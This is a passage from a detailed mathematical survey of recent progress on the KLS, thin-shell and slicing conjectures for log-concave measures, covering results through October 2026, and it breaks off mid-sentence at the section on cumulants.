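Guan deduced σ_n ≤ C log ψ_n from the trace bound. Klartag's bound on ψ_n then gives σ_n ≤ C log log n, and the slicing constant L_n, the reciprocal of the guaranteed section area, has a bound of the same order. Guan also pointed out that bounding ψ_n by a fixed power of σ_n, with no factor depending on n, would prove all three conjectures, because ψ_n would then be at most a power of its own logarithm.

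Later that month Klartag and Lehec (2024), in *Affirmative Resolution of Bourgain's Slicing Problem using Guan's Bound*, removed the last factor of log log n. They measure the size of a section through the isotropic constant

L_μ = e^(−Ent(μ)/n) · det Cov(μ)^(1/(2n)),

where Ent(μ) = −∫ρ log ρ is the entropy of a measure with density ρ. For an isotropic measure the determinant is 1, so the slicing problem asks whether the entropy can be lower than a Gaussian's by much more than order n. Since the average of A_t falls at the rate E A_t², Guan's bound implies that at a small constant time the trace of A_t is still of order n on average. Using Vitali Milman's theory of M-ellipsoids, which approximate a convex body in terms of covering numbers, Klartag and Lehec pass from a body with the largest possible isotropic constant to a projection of it. The projection has a comparable isotropic constant,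 and its average covariance is at least Id/4 at a constant time.

The last step compares X with (X + X′)/√2, where X′ is an independent copy of X. By the Shannon–Stam inequality, the entropy of (X + X′)/√2 is at least that of X. Estimates by Eldan and Dan Mikulincer show that the increase must be substantial if the covariance stays this large and X has much less entropy than a Gaussian. But for a log-concave vector the increase is at most of order n, which limits how low the entropy of X can be.

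A few weeks later, Bizeul (2025), in *The slicing conjecture via small ball estimates*, gave another proof from Guan's bound. It shows that an isotropic log-concave vector rarely falls in a small ball:

P(|X − y|² ≤ εn) ≤ ε^(cn) for every point y and every small ε.

Nikos Dafnis and Paouris had observed that this estimate is equivalent to a positive answer to the slicing problem. Lee and Vempala's version had the exponent cn/(ψ_n² log n), so a logarithm would have remained even if the KLS conjecture were true. Bizeul runs the localization up to a constant time. At that time, μ_t has Gaussian-type tails and, with positive probability, its covariance has trace at least cn. A theorem of Paouris then gives the estimate for μ_t, and a bound on how fast the measure of a ball can shrink transfers the estimate to μ. Silouanos Brazitikos has since found a proof that uses no random process. *Thin-Shell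 implies small-ball deviation via Gaussian tilts* (2026) describes its main tools as Gaussian reweightings of the measure and Klartag's improved Lichnerowicz inequality.

### The thin-shell conjecture

In July 2025 the thin-shell conjecture fell as well. Klartag and Lehec (2025), in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*, proved that Var(|X|²) ≤ Cn for every isotropic log-concave X. They begin with the inequality they had used in 2022, now without eigenfunctions. For a function u of mean zero, let

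‖u‖_{H⁻¹} = the supremum of E[u(X)g(X)] over functions g with E|∇g(X)|² ≤ 1.

If every partial derivative of f has mean zero, then Var f(X) is at most the sum of the numbers ‖∂_i f‖²_{H⁻¹}. For f(x) = |x|² this gives

Var(|X|²) ≤ 4 · Σ_i ‖x_i‖²_{H⁻¹},

so it is enough to show that the sum on the right is at most Cn.

For small ε, ε‖x_i‖_{H⁻¹} is to first order the root-mean-square distance that mass has to travel to turn μ into the measure with density 1 + εx_i relative to μ. That measure is nearly the exponential tilt of μ, whose density relative to μ is proportional to e^(εx_i). To bound the distance, Klartag and Lehec construct two random points that lie close together, one distributed according to μ and the other according to the tilted measure.

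They do this by running stochastic localization twice with the same Brownian path. The tilt vector θ_t starts at 0 in one run and at ε times the i-th unit vector in the other. As t grows, θ_t/t converges to a random point of μ in the first run and of the tilted measure in the second. The noise cancels when one run is subtracted from the other, and the difference v_t satisfies, to first order,

dv_t/dt = A_t v_t.

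No eigenvalue of A_t exceeds 1/t, so |v_t|/t never increases. The final distance therefore depends on how much A_t stretches v_t up to a constant time. Since the conjecture concerns the sum over all n coordinates, the proof still works if a few eigenvalues are large, and a variant of Guan's technique gives the estimate. Besides the variance bound, Klartag and Lehec prove P(| |X| − √n | ≥ t) ≤ Ce^(−c√t), which is not the best possible rate for large t.

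Solving the thin-shell problem did not improve the bound on ψ_n. If σ_k is bounded by a constant independent of k, Eldan's inequality κ_n ≤ C√(Σσ_k²/k) gives κ_n ≤ C√(log n), which already followed from Klartag's bound on C_P. Substituting this bound on κ_n into C_P ≤ Cκ_n√(log n) gives C_P ≤ C log n again.

### Moment measures and the sharp constant 8

A year later, Chen and Klartag (2026), in *Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality*, found the best constant:

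Var(|X|²) ≤ 8n.

The product of n centred exponentials attains equality. For uniform measures on convex bodies, the regular simplex is the worst case, with a variance slightly below 4n. The proof that the title refers to came from GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model. After general discussions with Klartag about moment measures, Chen prompted the model with a 2014 paper by Klartag on the subject and suggested bootstrapping a bound on a second moment. Chen and Klartag then checked and rewrote the proof.

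Let φ be a convex function for which e^(−φ) is a probability density, and let Y be a random point with this density. The moment measure of φ is the distribution of the vector ∇φ(Y). Dario Cordero-Erausquin and Klartag proved that every probability measure μ that has mean zero and does not lie in a hyperplane is the moment measure of some φ, which is unique up to translation. If μ has density ρ = e^(−V), the change-of-variables formula gives the Monge–Ampère equation

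ρ(∇φ(y)) · det ∇²φ(y) = e^(−φ(y)).

For the standard Gaussian, φ(y) is |y|²/2 plus a constant, and ∇φ is the identity map. For the centred exponential in dimension one, φ(y) = e^y − y.

The proof studies the matrix H = ∇²φ(Y). Integration by parts shows that the average of H is the covariance matrix of μ, so E H = Id when μ is isotropic. Another integration by parts, with X = ∇φ(Y), gives

E[X_i g(X)] = E Σ_j H_ij ∂_j g(X)

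for every smooth, compactly supported function g. A matrix with this property is called a Stein kernel of μ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖x_i‖²_{H⁻¹} is at most E Σ_j H_ij². Summing over i gives

Var(|X|²) ≤ 4N, where N = E Tr(H²).

It remains to show that N ≤ 2n. At a given point let λ₁, …, λ_n be the eigenvalues of H, and let φ_aij be the third derivatives of φ in the corresponding coordinates. Two sums of their squares enter the proof:

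D = E Σ φ_aij² / λ_a and Q = E Σ λ_a φ_aij² / (λ_i λ_j).

Taking logarithms in the Monge–Ampère equation gives log det H = V(∇φ) − φ. Differentiating twice, multiplying by H and averaging the trace leads to

N = D + Q + R,

where R contains the second derivatives of V and is nonnegative because V is convex.

Because φ is convex, functions u of Y satisfy the Brascamp–Lieb inequality, Var u(Y) ≤ E⟨H⁻¹∇u, ∇u⟩. The variances of the n² entries of H add up to N − n, so applying the inequality to each entry and summing gives the lower bound D ≥ N − n.

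The new observation was that Q ≥ D. Over the common denominator λ_aλ_iλ_j, the coefficient of φ_aij² in Q − D has numerator λ_a² − λ_iλ_j. This can be negative, but φ_aij does not depend on the order of its indices. The numerator can therefore be averaged over cyclic permutations of a, i and j, which turns it into

(1/6) · [(λ_a − λ_i)² + (λ_i − λ_j)² + (λ_j − λ_a)²].

Hence N ≥ D + Q ≥ 2D ≥ 2(N − n), so N ≤ 2n. For the exponential, H = e^Y is itself exponentially distributed, with density e^(−s) for s ≥ 0. Its second moment is 2, so the bound is sharp.

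The same calculation gives a sharp bound on all third moments together:

Σ_{i,j,k} (E[X_i X_j X_k])² ≤ 4n.

If M_i denotes the matrix E[X_i X⊗X], the average of ‖M_i‖²_HS over the n coordinate directions is therefore at most 4. Lee and Vempala's estimate was C√n. But κ_n depends on the worst direction, and the bound on the average alone would allow ‖M_i‖_HS to be as large as 2√n in one direction.

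### Letwin's theorem on quadratic forms

Controlling the worst direction requires quadratic functions other than |x|². For a general matrix A, *Mixture and separation of log-concave measures* (2026), also from July 2026, uses a bound on the standard deviation of ⟨AX,X⟩ with an extra factor of √(log n). It notes that the factor can be removed when A is the identity, by the solution of the thin-shell problem. In the same month Letwin removed it for every symmetric matrix M:

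Var⟨MX,X⟩ ≤ 2 · E|∇⟨MX,X⟩|² = 8 · ‖M‖²_HS.

The equality holds because the gradient is 2MX and X is isotropic. The theorem is the Poincaré inequality for quadratic forms, with constant 2. For M = Id it becomes the inequality of Chen and Klartag, so the constant is again the best possible.

When M has only nonnegative eigenvalues, the argument for N ≤ 2n also works for the matrix M^(1/2) H M^(1/2), whose average is M. It gives

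E Tr(MHMH) ≤ 2 Tr(M²).

Using the Stein kernel directly on ⟨Mx,x⟩ would instead require a bound on E Tr(M²H²), which can be larger because M and H need not commute. Letwin avoids the problem with a change of variables. Let |M| be the matrix M with each eigenvalue replaced by its absolute value, and put Z = |M|^(1/2) X. Then

⟨MX,X⟩ = ⟨SZ,Z⟩,

where S has the same eigenvectors as M and eigenvalues ±1. The vector Z is no longer isotropic, but the H⁻¹ inequality does not require that. The Stein kernel of Z is |M|^(1/2) H |M|^(1/2), and its squared norm is exactly Tr(|M|H|M|H). Multiplying by S does not change the norm, so the variance is at most 4 · 2 Tr(M²). An approximation covers matrices M that are not invertible.

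Bizeul and colleagues credit this extension of Chen and Klartag's argument to both Bizeul and Letwin. *Optimal MM\* bounds for convex bodies* (2026) also presents it in an appendix, as a minor adaptation that yields a dimension-free bound on κ_n.

### From quadratic forms to log^(1/4) n

The argument that gave κ_n ≤ 2√C_P applied the Poincaré inequality only to the quadratic form ⟨MX,X⟩, where M = E[⟨X,θ⟩ X⊗X] for a unit vector θ. Letwin's theorem supplies that inequality with the constant 2 in place of the unknown C_P, so

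‖M‖²_HS = E[⟨X,θ⟩⟨MX,X⟩] ≤ √Var⟨MX,X⟩ ≤ 2√2 · ‖M‖_HS.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and dividing by ‖M‖_HS gives κ_n ≤ 2√2. The product of exponentials shows that κ_n ≥ 2, so κ_n was now known to within a factor of √2.

Klartag's inequality C_P ≤ Cκ_n√(log n) now gives

C_P ≤ C√(log n), or ψ_n ≤ C(log n)^(1/4).

With the constant set to 1, the log^(1/4) n bound on ψ_n is 2.3 in dimension 10^12 and 3.9 in dimension 10^100, while √(log n) is 5.3 and 15.

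The proof uses stochastic localization only in Klartag's inequality. Moment measures control the third moments without any random process, and they give the estimate for one fixed measure at a time. The estimate then applies to μ_t at every time t of the localization, because μ_t is log-concave and a linear change of coordinates makes it isotropic.

### A constant bound for unconditional measures

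A proof of the full conjecture for unconditional measures appeared at the end of September 2026. These are the measures whose density at x depends only on |x₁|, …, |x_n|, as it does for the cube and all ℓ_p balls. Mikulincer and Zadik (2026), in *A dimension-free bound for the isoperimetric constant of unconditional log-concave measures*, proved that C_P ≤ C for all isotropic unconditional log-concave measures.

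The proof relies on the symmetry of an eigenfunction f with the smallest positive eigenvalue, 1/C_P. Under some regularity assumptions, one can choose f to be odd in one coordinate x_i and even in all the others. Mikulincer and Zadik add to the Laplace operator (taken with the sign that makes its eigenvalues nonnegative) the terms

(1/2) · Σ_j (f − R_j f) / (2x_j²),

where R_j f is the function f with the sign of x_j reversed. The coordinates in which f is even contribute nothing. The odd coordinate adds (1/2) · E[f(X)²/X_i²] to the energy E|∇f(X)|², which makes it easier to prove a lower bound. To transfer the lower bound to the original operator, the proof also has to show that the added term is at most a constant times the original energy. Inequalities of this type are called Hardy inequalities.

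For linear functions, the new operator produces a term of order 1/x_i, which is not square-integrable under μ. To remove this singularity, Mikulincer and Zadik stretch each coordinate near zero. The density of the stretched measure η has an extra factor q(|y_j|) for each coordinate, where

q(r) = (r/√(S² + r²))^(1/2)

and S is a constant. The factor vanishes at r = 0 and approaches 1 far away. The map from η back to μ never increases distances, so C_P(μ) ≤ C_P(η), although η is not log-concave. Operators that combine derivatives and reflections in this way are called Dunkl operators, after Charles Dunkl, who introduced them in 1989.

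When S² ≥ ‖Cov(η)‖, the central theorem shows that C_P(η) is either greater than S²/3 or at most a constant times ‖Cov(η)‖. For S ≥ 1, ‖Cov(η)‖ is at most 14S^(2/3), so a large enough constant S meets the condition. The rest of the proof rules out the first case through the choice of S.

A rough check puts the constant C at about 10^12. Preliminary calculations suggest that it could be lowered to 8, and a product of two-sided exponentials shows that it must be at least 2. AI models generated the core ideas of the proof. They proposed the Dunkl operators after Mikulincer and Zadik had spent about three weeks exploring an information-theoretic approach with them. The method depends on knowing in which coordinates f is odd or even, and a general convex body has no reflection symmetries to provide this.

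### What was missing at the end of September 2026

The table gives the order of the best general upper bound on each quantity. The slicing constant is L_n.

| Quantity | Start of 2024 | End of 2024 | July 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_n | √(log n) | constant | constant | constant |
| σ_n | √(log n) | log log n | constant | constant |
| κ_n | √(log n) | √(log n) | √(log n) | constant |
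| ψ_n | √(log n) | √(log n) | √(log n) | (log n)^(1/4) |

A smaller constant in the bound on κ_n could not have removed the remaining power of log n, because for the product of exponentials, ‖A_t‖ becomes large at a time of order 1/log n. A proof of the conjecture therefore had to bound C_P without first showing that ‖A_t‖ stays bounded up to a constant time.

The Poincaré inequality held with constant 1 for linear functions and 2 for quadratic forms, but the conjecture concerns all functions. The centred exponential has Poincaré constant 4, so these two classes are not enough to determine C_P.

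Moment measures do give an inequality for every function f, namely

Var f(X) ≤ E⟨H∇f(X), ∇f(X)⟩, with X = ∇φ(Y).

The conjecture would follow if H were bounded by a constant multiple of the identity matrix. But H equals the identity only on average, and for the exponential distribution it is 1 + X, which is unbounded. The bound E Tr(H²) ≤ 2n was enough to control the third moments of μ, but it allows H to be large where the gradient of f is large. When f is not quadratic, higher moments also enter, and there was no corresponding dimension-free bound for them.

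## Song and Zhang's criterion and the iterated-logarithm bound, 1 October 2026

Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang (2026), in *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant*, found a criterion under which bounds on moments of every order imply a Poincaré inequality for all functions. The first version of their paper appeared on 1 October 2026 under the title "An O(4^(log* n)) bound for the KLS constant". It did not yet have bounds of every order that were independent of the dimension, so it fell short of the conjecture. It proved

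ψ_n ≤ C · 4^(log* n), or C_P ≤ C · 16^(log* n).

Here log* n, the iterated logarithm, is the number of times one must take the natural logarithm, starting from n, to reach a value of at most 1.

### Exponential tilts and tilt averages

For a log-concave measure μ and a vector z, the exponential tilt μ_z is the probability measure whose density relative to μ is

e^(⟨x,z⟩ − Λ(z)), where Λ(z) = log ∫ e^(⟨x,z⟩) dμ(x).

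Tilting shifts mass in the direction of z. Stochastic localization also multiplies μ by a tilting factor, along with the Gaussian factor e^(−t|x|²/2). Klartag used tilts in 2006 to bound the slicing constant by a multiple of n^(1/4), as Klartag and Lehec (2026) recall in *A note on slicing*.

The tilt average of a function f is its average under the tilted measure, as a function of z:

F_f(z) = ∫ f dμ_z.

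At z = 0 it is the ordinary average of f. Its Taylor coefficients at zero are the tensors

T_d f = (1/d!) · ∇^d F_f(0), for d ≥ 1.

T_d f has d indices and hence n^d entries. Write |T_d f| for its Hilbert–Schmidt norm and ‖f‖ for the square root of ∫ f² dμ. For a random point X of a measure with mean zero, differentiating once and twice gives

T_1 f = E[f(X) X] and T_2 f = ½ · Cov(f(X), X⊗X).

If μ is isotropic, the coordinates x₁, …, x_n are orthonormal functions and the entries of T_1 f are the coefficients of f along them, so |T_1 f| ≤ ‖f‖. For any symmetric matrix M of norm 1, the inner product of M with the second tensor, T_2 f, is half the covariance of f(X) and ⟨MX,X⟩. Letwin's theorem bounds the variance of ⟨MX,X⟩ by 8, so |T_2 f| ≤ √2 · ‖f‖. The results of July 2026 had therefore settled the first two orders.

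When f is the linear function ⟨x,θ⟩, the tilt average is the derivative of Λ in the direction θ. Then T_2 f is half the third-moment matrix in the definition of κ_n, and T_d f is obtained the same way from the cumulant tensor of order d + 1. The Taylor tensors thus extend κ_n to all orders and all functions.

### The exponential and the Gaussian

Take the centred exponential variable X = Y − 1 and let f(x) = x. Multiplying the density e^(−y) of Y by e^(zy) and normalizing gives the density (1 − z)e^(−(1−z)y), under which Y has mean 1/(1 − z). Therefore

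F_f(z) = 1/(1 − z) − 1 = z + z² + z³ + …

for |z| < 1. Every Taylor coefficient is 1, and ‖f‖ = 1 as well.

Other functions have larger coefficients. For f = e^(sY) with s < 1/2, the same calculation gives F_f(z) = (1 − z)/(1 − s − z), which is infinite at z = 1 − s. As s approaches 1/2, this point also approaches 1/2, so the coefficients grow almost like 2^d. These functions show that the exponential has C_P = 4. Over all f with ‖f‖ = 1, the largest value of |T_d f|² is the binomial coefficient "2d − 2 choose d − 1". It equals 1, 2, 6 and 20 for d = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it never exceeds 4^(d−1). The value 2 for d = 2 shows that the factor √2 in Letwin's theorem is the best possible. The smallest R such that |T_d f| ≤ R^d‖f‖ for every f and d is 2, and C_P = R².

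For the standard Gaussian, tilting by z only moves the mean to z, so F_f(z) is the average of f(X + z). Expanding f in Hermite polynomials gives |T_d f| ≤ ‖f‖/√(d!), which is about 0.0005‖f‖ for d = 10. For measures with exponential tails, the coefficients do not shrink, and allowing the Taylor tensors to grow geometrically accommodates these measures.

### The criterion

Let μ be a log-concave measure with mean zero and covariance at most the identity. Suppose that for some R ≥ 1,

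|T_d f| ≤ R^d · ‖f‖ for every f in L²(μ) and every d ≥ 1.

Then C_P(μ) ≤ C · R², with a universal constant C. This follows from Theorem 5.1 in Song and Zhang's paper, and Bizeul and colleagues give a full proof using a similar argument. The dimension does not appear in the bound, so the conjecture follows if one value of R works for all isotropic log-concave measures.

The hypothesis mentions every function f, but it is really a condition on polynomials. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, write

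T_d f = E[f(X) · A_d(X)] / d!,

where A_d is the Appell tensor of μ, whose entries are polynomials of degree d. In dimension one, for an isotropic measure, the first three polynomials A_d/d! are

x, (x² − 1)/2 and (x³ − 3x − E X³)/6.

Each has mean zero and is the derivative of the next. In higher dimensions, each symmetric tensor T of norm 1 with d indices gives a polynomial p(x) = ⟨T, A_d(x)⟩/d!. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the hypothesis at degree d holds for all f exactly when every such p has variance at most R^(2d).

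If μ is isotropic, the Poincaré inequality also implies such a bound. The partial derivatives of p are polynomials of the same kind with degree d − 1, and they have mean zero when d ≥ 2. Applying the inequality d − 1 times reduces the degree to one, where isotropy gives the exact variance, so Var(p) ≤ C_P^(d−1). The hypothesis therefore always holds with R = √C_P, and the criterion loses at most a constant factor.

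For the same reason, the criterion by itself cannot improve a bound on C_P. Putting R = √C_P into the conclusion gives only C_P ≤ C · C_P. Estimates for the polynomials must come from another source, as the estimate for quadratic forms came from moment measures.

### Following the energy of the first eigenfunction

The proof assumes that μ is regular, meaning that V is smooth, that its derivatives grow at most polynomially, and that ∇²V lies between a·Id and b·Id for some positive a and b. The final bound does not depend on a or b, so it extends to every log-concave measure, since each is a limit of regular ones. Regularity guarantees that λ₁ = 1/C_P has an eigenfunction, whereas the exponential distribution, for example, has none.

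Let f be this eigenfunction, so that Lf = −λ₁f, where L is the Laplace operator of μ, and normalize it so that ‖f‖ = 1. Its energy ∫|∇f|² dμ is λ₁, which the proof has to bound from below. Put h₁ = f. Given h_i, take its gradient and subtract the mean:

g_i = ∇h_i − ∫∇h_i dμ.

Then apply the inverse of −L to each component of g_i and multiply by a number α_{i+1}:

h_{i+1} = α_{i+1} · (−L)^(−1) g_i.

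Each gradient adds an index, so h₂ is a vector at each point, h₃ is a matrix, and so on. Bizeul and colleagues compare the construction with Fathi's earlier work on higher-order Stein kernels.

The number α_{i+1} makes the energy of h_{i+1} equal to ‖g_i‖². If v_i is the energy ‖∇h_i‖², then

v_{i+1} = v_i − p_i, where p_i = |∫∇h_i dμ|².

Each step thus loses exactly the energy of the average gradient. Since v₁ = λ₁,

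λ₁ = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N + v_{N+1} for every N.

For the standard Gaussian, one can take f(x) = x₁, which has a constant gradient, so g₁ is zero and the first step loses all the energy. In general, the average gradient may be only a small part of the gradient, and the chain can be very long. Klartag's proof of the improved Lichnerowicz inequality used only the first average gradient, ∫∇f dμ.

The rest of the proof shows that the chain eventually loses more than half of λ₁, and that this is impossible if λ₁R² is too small.

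### Log-concavity and symmetry

The proof uses log-concavity in a substantial way only in Bochner's formula. Applied to each component of h_i, the formula gives

‖Lh_i‖² ≥ ‖∇²h_i‖² + a · v_i.

Integration by parts shows that α_{i+1}∇h_{i+1} is the orthogonal projection of ∇²h_i onto the line through ∇h_{i+1}. Its norm is also that of Lh_{i+1}, because −Lh_{i+1} = α_{i+1}g_i and ‖g_i‖ = ‖∇h_{i+1}‖. By Pythagoras,

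‖∇²h_i‖² = ‖Lh_{i+1}‖² + χ_i, where χ_i = ‖∇²h_i − α_{i+1}∇h_{i+1}‖².

Substituting this into Bochner's inequality and summing over i gives

λ₁² = ‖Lh₁‖² ≥ Σ χ_i + a · Σ v_i.

Because a is positive, the energies v_i tend to zero. Let N be the first index with v_{N+1} < λ₁/2, so that p₁ + … + p_N > λ₁/2. For 2 ≤ i ≤ N, we have v_i ≥ λ₁/2 and ‖Lh_i‖² = α_i²v_i ≤ λ₁², so α_i² ≤ 2λ₁.

The bound Σχ_i ≤ λ₁² controls how far the tensors are from being symmetric. The tensor ∇²h_i is symmetric in its first two indices because partial derivatives commute. The gradient ∇h_{i+1} need not have this symmetry, since (−L)^(−1) is applied between the two derivatives. But α_{i+1}∇h_{i+1} is within √χ_i of ∇²h_i, so it is nearly symmetric when χ_i is small.

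For indices further back, the proof follows the recursion to an earlier step, at which they were the first two. Passing from one g to the next multiplies an error by at most √2. Altogether, averaging g_i over all permutations of its first q indices changes it by a squared norm of at most

(C^q/λ₁) · (χ_{i−q+1} + … + χ_{i−1}).

Each χ_j appears in fewer than q of these sums, so the errors add up to at most qC^qλ₁ along the whole chain. For i < N, the squared norm of g_i is between λ₁/2 and λ₁, so when the chain is much longer than qC^q, most of the tensors g_i are close to symmetric in their first q indices.

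### From degree d to degree 2d

The tilt averages enter through the identity

F_{−Lu}(z) = ⟨z, F_{∇u}(z)⟩.

The proof uses the fact that the Laplace operator of the tilted measure μ_z sends u to Lu + ⟨z,∇u⟩, which has average zero under μ_z. Because of the factor z on the right, the coefficients of degree d + 1 on the left depend on those of degree d on the right.

At first order the identity gives T_1(−Lh_i) = ∫∇h_i dμ. For i ≥ 2, −Lh_i is α_i g_{i−1}, and so

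p_i = α_i² · |T_1 g_{i−1}|² ≤ 2λ₁ · |T_1 g_{i−1}|².

The first loss needs a separate estimate. Klartag's proof of the improved Lichnerowicz inequality bounds the average gradient of f by λ₁ · √‖Cov(μ)‖, which is at most λ₁ here. Hence p₁ ≤ λ₁², and

p₁ + … + p_N ≤ λ₁² + 2λ₁ · S₁, where S₁ = |T_1 g₁|² + … + |T_1 g_{N−1}|².

The hypothesis with d = 1 bounds each term of S₁ by R²λ₁. If R²λ₁ = 1/1000, each step loses at most λ₁/500, so the chain needs more than 250 steps to lose half its energy. Nothing so far limits the length of the chain, so this is not a contradiction.

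The higher degrees supply a better estimate of S₁. Write sym_q for the average over all permutations of a tensor's first q indices. Comparing coefficients in the identity gives

sym_{d+1}(T_d g_i) = α_i · T_{d+1} g_{i−1}.

Going one step back along the chain raises the degree by one and brings in a factor α_i, which is at most √(2λ₁). By the hypothesis, the extra degree costs at most a factor R. The exchange is favourable when λ₁R² is small. After d steps back,

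|sym_{2d}(T_d g_i)|² ≤ (2λ₁)^d · |T_{2d} g_{i−d}|².

This bounds only the symmetrized tensor, and symmetrizing can reduce a nonzero tensor to zero, as it does an antisymmetric matrix. But T_d g_i is exactly symmetric in its first d indices, which come from the Taylor expansion, and nearly symmetric in the remaining i indices, which come from g_i.

The case d = 1 shows why this helps. Let T_abc be symmetric in its last two indices, and suppose that symmetrizing the first two gives zero, so that T_abc = −T_bac. Using the two rules in turn,

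T_abc = −T_bac = −T_bca = T_cba = T_cab = −T_acb = −T_abc,

so T is zero. Bizeul and colleagues prove a quantitative version by counting subsets of indices. If T is symmetric in its first d indices and also in the next 2d, then |T| ≤ 4^d · |sym_{2d} T|. Allowing for the imperfect symmetry of g_i, they obtain, for 2d ≤ i ≤ N,

|T_d g_i|² ≤ (Cλ₁)^d · |T_{2d} g_{i−d}|² + (C^d R^(2d)/λ₁) · (χ_{i−2d+1} + … + χ_{i−1}).

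The proof doubles the degree at each step, which keeps the total loss small. To reach degree D, it applies the symmetrization lemma at d = 1, 2, 4, …, D/2. Each application loses a factor of 4^d, and these factors multiply to less than 4^D. A small enough λ₁R² outweighs this loss.

### The contradiction

Let S_d be the sum of |T_d g_i|² over i from 1 to N − d, which agrees with the definition of S₁. Summing the last estimate over i gives

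S_d ≤ (Cλ₁)^d · S_{2d} + 4d · C^d λ₁ R^(2d).

The second term includes the first 2d − 1 indices, for which the estimate is unavailable. The hypothesis bounds each of their contributions by λ₁R^(2d). The rest of the term comes from the errors χ_j, each of which appears at most 2d times in a total of at most λ₁². The chain's length N does not appear.

Multiplying by (Cλ₁)^(d−1) gives

(Cλ₁)^(d−1) S_d ≤ (Cλ₁)^(2d−1) S_{2d} + 4d · C^(2d−1) (λ₁R²)^d.

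The first term on the right is the left-hand side with 2d in place of d, so these terms cancel when the inequalities for d = 1, 2, 4 and so on are added. The sum ends because S_d = 0 once d ≥ N.

Now suppose that λ₁R² ≤ 1/(100C²), where C ≥ 1 is the constant in these inequalities. Then the last term is at most 4d/100^d, and

S₁ ≤ 4/100 + 8/100² + 16/100⁴ + … < 1/20.

Since λ₁ is also at most 1/100, the lost energies add up to at most

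λ₁² + 2λ₁S₁ ≤ 0.01λ₁ + 0.1λ₁ = 0.11λ₁.

But N was chosen so that they exceed λ₁/2. The assumption is therefore false, and C_P = 1/λ₁ < 100C²R².

The hypothesis also implies that F_f extends analytically to the ball of radius 1/R in complex n-dimensional space. Bizeul and colleagues do not know whether complex analysis could give another proof of the criterion.

### A shorter derivation

Li and Zadik (2026), in *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation*, found a shorter way from the Taylor bounds to the Poincaré inequality, based on the work of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan. It uses the H⁻¹ norm from the thin-shell proofs. For every f with mean zero and ‖f‖ = 1, and every s > 0,

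‖f‖²_{H⁻¹} ≤ s + Σ_{d≥1} |T_d f|² / s^(d−1).

The supremum of the left-hand side over all such f is C_P. If |T_d f| ≤ R^d, taking s = 2R² makes both terms on the right at most 2R², so C_P ≤ 4R². For the exponential distribution, where R = 2, the bound is 16, while the true value of C_P is 4.

The proof again solves a chain of Poisson equations, but it starts from an arbitrary f, and it looks for solutions only among tensor fields that are symmetric together with their gradients. This makes the symmetry exact, so the proof needs neither the combinatorial lemma nor the errors χ_i. The mean of the d-th field U_d is T_d f itself. The cost is that the usual Bochner formula no longer suffices after the first step, and Li and Zadik take the replacement from Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan. Writing w_m for the variance of the m-th field, with w₀ = 1, they obtain

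w_m² ≤ (w_{m+1} + |T_{m+1} f|²) · (w_{m−1} − a·w_m).

If w₁ were too large, the ratios w_m/w_{m−1} would increase without limit. That is impossible, because w_m cannot exceed w_{m−1}/a.

### Curvature, degree and the iterated logarithm

A measure with positive curvature, in the sense of strong log-concavity, does not need the Taylor bound at every degree. Suppose that μ is t-strongly log-concave and that the bound holds for degrees up to D, where D is a power of two. The inequality λ₁² ≥ a · Σv_i now holds with a = t. Each of the first N energies is at least λ₁/2, so the chain has length N ≤ 2λ₁/t. One can then stop the doubling at degree D and use the hypothesis to bound S_D by NλR^(2D), with λ = λ₁. When the largest eigenvalue of the covariance is 1, the rest of the proof gives

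C_P ≤ C · R² · t^(−1/(D+1)).

For D = 1, isotropy allows R = 1, and the criterion gives C_P ≤ C/√t, which is Klartag's improved Lichnerowicz inequality up to the constant. The criterion therefore extends that inequality from linear functions to polynomials of higher degree. For D = 2, the hypothesis holds by Letwin's theorem, and C_P is at most of order t^(−1/3).

Stochastic localization can reach a time t of order 1/log n while keeping the covariance bounded. At that time, D = 1 gives C_P ≤ C√(log n), the record from July 2026, and D = 2 gives C(log n)^(1/3). If D is of order log log n, the factor that is a power of t is bounded by a constant, and the estimate can depend on the dimension only through R, the bound on polynomials of degree up to D.

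Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe the argument in the first version of Song and Zhang's paper as combining variance estimates for higher-degree polynomials, a comparison between spectrum and curvature, and stochastic localization. That version obtained its final bound by iterating the curvature bounds, and Li and Zadik also describe the approach as recursive. An iterated logarithm arises naturally from a recursion in which each round replaces n with log n. If each round loses a factor of 4 in ψ_n, the total loss after log* n rounds is 4^(log* n).

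Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan had also obtained an iterated-logarithm bound by a different argument, and theirs grew like the fourth root of the iterated logarithm. Proving the Taylor bound at all degrees with a universal R was enough to remove the dependence of the bound on n. Song and Zhang did this in the second version of their paper, posted on 4 October 2026, and Bizeul and colleagues did it in their own paper. Li and Zadik note that both papers rely on bounds for cumulants of all orders.

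### How large 4^(log* n) is

For n = 1,000, taking natural logarithms repeatedly gives about 6.91, 1.93 and 0.66, so log* n = 3. The value rises to 4 just above n = 3.8 million and stays there until n has more than 1.6 million digits. The table compares the new bound on ψ_n with the previous one, setting unspecified constants to 1.

| n | log* n | 4^(log* n) | (log n)^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 64 | 1.6 |
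| 10^12 | 4 | 256 | 2.3 |
| 10^100 | 4 | 256 | 3.9 |
| 10^(10^6) | 4 | 256 | 39 |
| 10^(10^12) | 5 | 1,024 | 1,232 |

The new bound is smaller than the earlier one only when (log n)^(1/4) exceeds 1,024. This requires log n to exceed 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, at which point n has about 478 billion digits. In dimension 10^100, the new bound on C_P is 65,536 and the earlier one is 15.

The improvement is therefore asymptotic. As n grows, 4^(log* n) eventually falls below the logarithm of n repeated any fixed number of times, such as log log log n, but it still tends to infinity.

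## The full conjecture: the proof by Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, 4 October 2026

Song and Zhang's criterion requires a bound |T_d f| ≤ R^d · ‖f‖ on the Taylor tensors of every function f at every degree d, with the same R in every dimension. Isotropy and Letwin's theorem had already settled d = 1 and d = 2. Bizeul and colleagues prove the bound for all d in two stages. They first use Eldan's original process to bound the cumulants of the measure, which are the Taylor tensors of linear functions. They then extend the bound to other functions by making f part of a coordinate of a log-concave measure in a much higher dimension.

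### Cumulants of every order

The cumulant tensor of order m is the m-th derivative at zero of Λ(z) = log ∫ e^(⟨x,z⟩) dμ(x). Write it as

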